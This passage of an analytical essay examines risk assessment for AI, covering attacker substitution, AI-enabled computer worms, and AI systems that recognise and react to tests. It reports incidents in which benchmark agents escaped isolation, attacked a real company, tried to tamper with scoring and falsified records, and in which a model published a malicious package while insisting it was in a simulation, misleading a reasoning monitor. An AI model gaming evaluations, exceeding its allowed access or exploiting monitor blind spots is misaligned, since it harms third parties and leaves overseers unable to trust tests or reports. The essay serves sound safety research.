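| No safeguard | 80 × 0.10 = 8.0 | 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 | 9.2 |
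| Narrow safeguard, nobody switches | 80 × 0.01 = 0.8 | 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Narrow safeguard, everyone switches to route 2 | 0 | 100 × 0.06 = 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Broad safeguard, nobody switches | 80 × 0.05 = 4.0 | 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 | 4.6 |

If choices are fixed, the narrow safeguard prevents 78 per cent of successful attacks and is clearly the better purchase. If everyone on route 1 switches, it prevents only 35 per cent, and the broad safeguard is better. (Even if all 100 attackers then chose route 1, the broad safeguard would hold the total to 5.0.)

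Each attacker who switches adds 0.05 expected successes, so the narrow safeguard remains better than the 4.6 in the last row as long as fewer than 52 of the 80 switch. In practice, the number who switch could be small. Some attackers might give up, and others might lack the skills for route 2 and succeed less than 6 per cent of the time. The defender can't use a model with only one route to estimate how many attackers would switch or how often they would succeed.

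This is a problem for one of the main uses Murray and colleagues propose, finding the steps where attacks most often fail and deciding where to spend on defence. As with the BTRA, the estimates are better suited to describing the risk at one time than to comparing ways of reducing it.

### Attackers can change the score

SaferAI's calculation starts with an AI system's performance on a benchmark, but attackers can change that too. *The “Bubble” of Risk* reports that about $36 of computing raised a cyber agent's success rate on a set of hacking puzzles by over 40 per cent relative to its starting rate. For example, an agent that solved 30 per cent of the puzzles would then solve more than 42 per cent.

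A developer who tests a system once, as released, may therefore underestimate what it can do for someone willing to spend a little money on it. Hacking especially favours the attacker because it is usually obvious whether an attempt has worked, which makes improvement easier. The 40 per cent figure comes from puzzles, so we cannot infer from it how much more damage real attacks would do.

SaferAI's method could fairly easily account for attackers improving an AI system. The model accepts a range of benchmark scores as well as a single one, so an analyst could enter the scores that the improved system might reach. Someone would still have to estimate how much effort attackers would make, which depends on what they expect to gain.

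### Able and willing

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), separate what attackers can do from what they want to do. The paper covers malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy or lock data. The two best-known examples are from 2017. By the paper's estimate, WannaCry did roughly $1 billion of damage and NotPetya roughly $10 billion. Both used powerful attack code leaked from the US National Security Agency, and Halstead and Righetti think the difficulty of writing such code is the main thing that stops others from doing the same.

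They divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class i, the chance of an attack in a given year is

pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

where willingness is the chance that at least one member of the class would attack if able. The chance of an attack by any class is then 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), and multiplying this by the damage gives the expected harm from the first major attack. AI changes only the capability terms.

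The median estimates of willingness show where people disagree:

| Willing to attack within a year, if able | Halstead and Righetti | Cyber experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional hackers working alone | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Experienced teams of about ten | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | 3% | 35% | 5% |

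Superforecasters are people with very good records in forecasting tournaments. For the teams of ten, the estimates range from Halstead and Righetti's 4 per cent to the superforecasters' 90 per cent. If AI gave these teams a hypothetical 50 per cent chance of being capable, their chance of attacking would be 2 per cent on the first estimate and 45 per cent on the second.

Willingness is still an input, but the reasons behind it are stated, so others can dispute them. Criminal gangs have to worry about attracting too much attention. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, for example, but it arrested members of one group after an attack on a US fuel pipeline caused a diplomatic incident, and another group avoids certain sectors for this reason. North Korea has made far more money from targeted thefts than from WannaCry, so it may be less interested in worms. These are judgments about what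 else an attacker could do, which SaferAI's scenarios leave out. However, AI might make targeted thefts easier too, and the model cannot lower North Korea's willingness to use worms in response.

The disagreement matters less if AI makes lone hackers capable attackers. Halstead and Righetti's survey suggests that there are between 10,000 and 100,000 professional lone hackers and about a million hobbyists. With that many people, it is likely that at least one would try an attack, even if we can't predict what any particular hacker will do. The critique of PRA is therefore weaker here than for bioterrorism, where a few groups might account for most of the risk.

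Halstead and Righetti asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write this kind of attack code within three months. They estimated the extra expected damage from the first major worm at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. They left out later attacks because the first might lead to better defences or inspire imitators, and they did not know how to model either effect. The estimate also leaves out any benefit of AI to defenders, who could use the same abilities to find and repair flaws.

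The survey was small, with 21 respondents in the first round and only four cyber experts in the second. The median expert expected AI to reach the specified ability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but both groups answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was much better at this kind of work. Halstead and Righetti now think the forecasts look conservative. They also left out worms that change after release. The Scientific American article *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* has since described a laboratory prototype of one that learns as it spreads.

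### Counting the effort

Safeguards have a larger role in the UK AI Security Institute's example of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In the example, a hypothetical developer hires testers to try to get harmful help from its AI system and measures how much effort they need. The developer then uses this figure in a model to estimate how many would-be attackers the extra effort would deter and how much harm would remain.

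This comes closer to what the National Research Council had in mind. In the model, the number of people who persist depends on the defence, so a better safeguard changes both the attackers' behaviour and their chance of success. SaferAI could add something similar, and Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the risk by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI system. But a single multiplier would treat an attacker who fails to get access as harmless, even though that person might go elsewhere.

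The same problem affects the safety case. Suppose route 1 in the invented example is one company's AI system and route 2 is a rival's. If every attacker switches to the rival's system, misuse of the first company's system will fall to zero, but six attacks will still succeed. The first company's safeguard has worked, and the company may reasonably say it isn't responsible for those six attacks, but a government that wants to know how much safer the public is will need to count them.

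### Are the numbers worth having?

The best argument for SaferAI's use of explicit numbers is that they make disagreements visible, as they did when Sherman Kent asked his colleagues what odds they had meant by a "serious possibility". Without the table of willingness, we might not have known that the largest disagreements were about organised groups and states rather than lone hackers.

Numbers also make it easier for a reviewer to find mistakes. Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, before sending it to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer and one model, and it didn't check whether the expert would notice if the model had left out something important.

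Even so, a critic might prefer to ask experts directly how much total harm they expect. Their answers can account for attackers who rush into a profitable crime and defenders who spend more as losses mount. Estimates of the chance of success at each step leave out these reactions, and multiplying the estimates together does not add them back. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, the real dispute may be about something the modeller's choice of structure leaves out.

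The National Research Council's complaint about the BTRA applies here too, because specialists would have to do the whole calculation in their heads. Two experts who give different totals may also be imagining different attacks. Breaking a question into parts has improved estimates in some studies, although Halstead and Righetti note that simple models often forecast at least as well as complex ones, especially when data are scarce.

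Halstead and Righetti estimated the damage from worms both by asking respondents directly and by using a model. When asked directly, respondents gave median estimates of total yearly damage that rose two- to fivefold with the new AI ability, to tens of billions of dollars. These figures should be higher than the model's, because they cover every attack in the year and the model covers only the first. Both methods give billions of dollars in extra damage, and this agreement is mildly reassuring. But the methods were not independent, because the respondents had read a shortened version of Halstead and Righetti's report before they answered.

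Data on real losses could eventually help to test these estimates. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, someone should review the model. They also plan to record predictions before experiments that compare people's performance with and without AI. These experiments would test the estimates for individual steps more fairly than yearly losses, which are harder to interpret because AI systems improve while attackers and defenders change what they do. If the tenfold rise didn't occur, the experts might have overestimated the AI, or defenders might have acted on the warning.

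## AI systems that may respond to being tested

The adversaries discussed so far have been people, but an AI system can also do harm that nobody asked for. Developers test systems before release partly to find out how often this happens. How much they can learn from these tests depends on why the system fails.

Suppose a company tests an AI system that repairs software. The system might occasionally garble a file, much as a pump occasionally fails to start. It might delete a safety check because that is the quickest way to clear an error message. Or it might leave the check alone whenever it detects signs of a test and delete it otherwise.

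Garbled files are random failures, and testers can count them. Deleting the check is a way of pursuing the task that the designers did not intend, and it is harder to anticipate because a capable system may find shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Testers can still count these shortcuts if the system takes them as often in tests as in real use. But if the system deletes the check only when it detects no sign of testing, the count will be wrong however many tests they run. This last behaviour depends on the assessment itself, so it is the only one of the three that fully reproduces the adversary problem.

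An AI system can respond to being tested without being hostile. It could learn in training that caution is rewarded in settings that look like tests. Drivers similarly slow down for speed cameras, so a town that measured speeding only at its most visible cameras would find very little of it.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a system passes all 3,000 of its tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5 per cent once p is above about 0.1 per cent. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

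Now suppose the system has evaluation awareness, meaning it can often tell when someone is testing it. If it recognises 90 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 tests are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the bound rises to about 1 per cent.

| Share of tests recognised | Informative tests | Upper bound on failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
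| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | 10% |
| All | 0 | none |

If the system recognises 90 per cent of the tests, the testers could restore the original bound by running ten times as many, but more tests of the same kind won't help if it recognises all of them.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and have the same mix of situations as real use, that testers notice every failure, and that they know what share of tests the system recognises. Its weakest assumption may be that the unrecognised tests are a random selection. Testers can probably make a routine request look real more easily than a chance to steal a company's passwords, so the 300 informative tests might include very few of the situations that worry them most.

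A system that mistakes real use for a test will behave well then too, which lowers the bound on its overall failure rate. If it made this mistake half the time, the 1 per cent bound would apply only to the other half, and the overall bound would be about 0.5 per cent.

### How well can AI systems tell?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 AI models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It asked each model up to five questions about whether a record came from a test, using the questions that worked best for that model. The UK AI Security Institute took part in the study.

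The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Joe Needham and others, which used 1,000 records and nine models, had found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the AI acts as an agent.

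The share of tests a model recognises depends on how readily it answers "test", so we can't read an AUROC of 0.89 as 89 per cent and look it up in the table above. These models gave that answer often. In a separate experiment, six models judged records of real coding sessions and answered "test" about half the time.

The models were also answering a direct question, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which the study did not check. Unprompted remarks about being tested give a lower limit, since a model may notice a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite a finding by the evaluator Apollo Research that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, and Anthropic's report that such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent over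 the course of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training.

Instead of asking the models, other researchers train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether its input is a test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that the signal grew with model size, following a power law. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROC above 0.7 for all six models it studied.

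A probe may pick up a difference that has no effect on what the model does. Several studies, also cited by Li and colleagues, provide stronger evidence. When researchers changed the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness, the model's safety-related behaviour also changed. So the ability to recognise tests is common, probably growing, and can affect behaviour, but we can't tell from these measurements how often it does so in ordinary tests.

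### Two incident reports

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, in which AI agents had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the benchmark was scored. Of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and for about 60 this was the primary motive. The agents believed the scorer would read their records to check whether they had solved the task as intended. At least a fifth showed a clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7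 per cent of the records contained small falsifications.

In fact, OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents were acting on a mistaken belief about the assessment, like a terrorist who plans around a defence that doesn't exist. Anyone using the real scoring rules to predict the agents' behaviour would have got it wrong.

But the agents seem to have acted to raise their scores, not to appear safe. METR found that they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that a typical example of the worst cases was a malicious file submitted with a misleading description. The report is therefore strong evidence that AI agents can study an assessment and adapt to it, but much weaker evidence that they behave well to fool the people running it.

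The investigators had six days at OpenAI to examine more than a thousand very long records, so they left most of the reading to AI systems, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI also chose which period they could examine. The investigators could not rule out deception that was better hidden.

Anthropic published its own assessment in September 2026 of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its surroundings were real. It found no attempt to conceal anything.

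In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed the evidence it had seen, piece by piece, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only 1 per cent of it as real.

Anthropic also reran the model from a point just before it committed to the plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. These raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of reruns with or without them. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package as planned. This looks more like a system pursuing its task too hard than one that behaves well only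 when it infers that it is being watched.

The model acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions, and in 27 per cent when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read. This was the one small sign that the audience affected what the model said. It is a reason to be careful with what a model says about itself, but it doesn't show that the model acted differently when observed.

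In a later simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, and in every one of those it treated the situation as fake in some way. Two newer models caused severe harm in about a third of runs, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Believing they were in a test seems to have made the models behave worse, which is the opposite of the assumption in the table above. The stated belief may have been partly an excuse, though, so we can't be sure that it caused the harm. If it did, a test would overestimate the failure rate in real use, unless the model also mistook real use for a test, as Mythos 5 apparently did. Testers who know only that a system can recognise tests therefore don't know whether their estimate is too high or too low.

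### Waiting for a bad day

Even an accurate average chance of success can mislead if an attacker can choose when to act. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who checks the chance of success each day and attacks only when it is high enough. The more patient the attacker, the more likely the attack is to succeed when it comes.

Here is a version with invented numbers. A safeguard fails 0.5 per cent of the time on 99 days out of a hundred. On the hundredth day, perhaps during a software update, it fails 50 per cent of the time. Its average failure rate is

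(99 × 0.5% + 1 × 50%)/100 ≈ 1%

Someone who acts on a random day succeeds about 1 per cent of the time, but someone who can wait for a bad day succeeds half the time. The 1 per cent average is correct and would be adequate for assessing a pump that has to start on a random day.

The actor could be a person misusing an AI system or the system itself. Either would need to recognise the bad day, and the chance of success depends heavily on how precisely it can be identified. An actor that could only narrow it down to ten days and had to pick one at random would have about a 5 per cent chance of success.

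Persistence can have a similar effect without waiting. An agent that tried once every day would have about a 70 per cent chance of getting through at least once in the hundred days. But it would usually fail dozens of times first, which would give the defenders a good chance to notice. The patient actor makes a single attempt, so the defenders may get no warning. The agents in both incident reports were extremely persistent, which is worrying, but their persistence also left a lot of evidence.

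### Safeguards that share a weakness

Developers often rely on several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two monitors each miss 1 per cent of harmful actions. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss one harmful action in 10,000. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared weakness, both will miss about one in 200, fifty times as many.

As with the reactor's backup pump, the chance that both monitors miss depends on how often the second misses when the first already has. Here that is about 50 per cent, not 1 per cent, so both miss about one time in 200. If someone can find the shared weakness and use it on purpose, that estimate is far too low.

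Anthropic found a weakness of this kind when it checked which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor that reads a model's written reasoning flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The argument that seems to have helped the model carry on also misled the monitor, so the monitor was least reliable when the model was misbehaving. Some other safeguards did much better. Anthropic's classifiers for hacking requests, for example, which it switches off for such exercises, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

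Copies of an AI system share weaknesses too, so their failures provide less evidence than the same number of independent failures would. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, but four of those runs were of the same exercise, with the same model attacking the same real company. In the OpenAI case, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the message board soon joined the attack.

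### A version of PRA for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to assess an AI system's risks to society as a whole. Assessors work through a long list covering the system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if that item were as strong as it plausibly could be and everything else stayed the same. They then trace the steps between the system and the harm, forwards with event trees and backwards from the harm to its possible causes.

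Assessors place the severity and likelihood of each scenario in broad bands because there are too few past cases for exact figures. They must write down their evidence and assumptions. If estimates within a team differ widely, the members discuss why and revise their estimates. A spreadsheet combines the results into a report card.

Wisakanto and colleagues recognize the adversary problem. They list strategic deception as a hazard, warn that safeguards that work in testing may fail in use, and note that an AI system can discover and exploit new ways to fail. They compare assessing modern AI to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

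The framework's main methods can therefore describe strategic behaviour, but they do not calculate it. An assessor can write a scenario in which a system hides an ability during testing, and assign it a likelihood. If the developer then changes the tests, the methods do not calculate how the system would respond, so the assessor has to make a new judgment. The framework allows but does not require assessors to add diagrams of how decisions are made, which could help.

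DHS relied on its analysts' judgment in much the same way. The newer framework is more careful in that it records the reasoning and avoids false precision. But broad bands do not prevent shared mistakes. If every assessor relies on the same test results that showed no problem, and the system recognised the tests, they may all choose the same wrong band.

### What reruns can tell us

One reply is that AI systems, unlike terrorists, are available for study. Developers can copy a system, inspect it, retrain it and run it thousands of times. They can also have it repeat a decision with one sentence of the input changed.

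Anthropic did almost exactly this with Mythos 5. It reran the model from points near its harmful actions, with a reminder to stay within the limits of the task. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped 90 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 55 per cent when one more step followed the reminder, and to 40 per cent when three did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. These observed frequencies show how the system responds when a safeguard changes, which the BTRA could not show for terrorists.

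Rerun results are less useful as estimates of how often harm will occur in the world. A rerun is also a test, and a model may correctly conclude that it is in a simulation. Anthropic's simulations also used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the company warns against taking the 82 per cent figure at face value. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions, but these can still mislead if a safeguard works only because the system recognises the test.

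Rerunning one situation a thousand times gives a precise answer about that situation but very little information about a different one. Records of real behaviour avoid some of the artificiality of tests, but it is hard to choose the right denominator for a rate. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but many of those records came from work unrelated to hacking. A useful rate would count only the runs in which a model had a similar opportunity.

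Inspecting an AI system can help show whether it is underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was probably not doing so. But this method depends on the written reasoning being a fair guide to what the model is doing, and Mythos 5's reasoning was a poor guide. Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity and found only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

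Researchers might do better by suppressing evaluation awareness directly. In the example of the 3,000 tests, this could make the 2,700 recognised tests informative again. Researchers would have to show that the suppression worked in nearly all of the tests and didn't change the system in other ways, because they will release the system without it.

Retraining can fix a known problem, but it also produces a different system, whose failure rate needs measuring again. Tests may not detect the change that matters. Before release, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some extra training on respecting limits and one without. The version without it did slightly worse on safety tests, though within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now thinks leaving out the extra training was a mistake.
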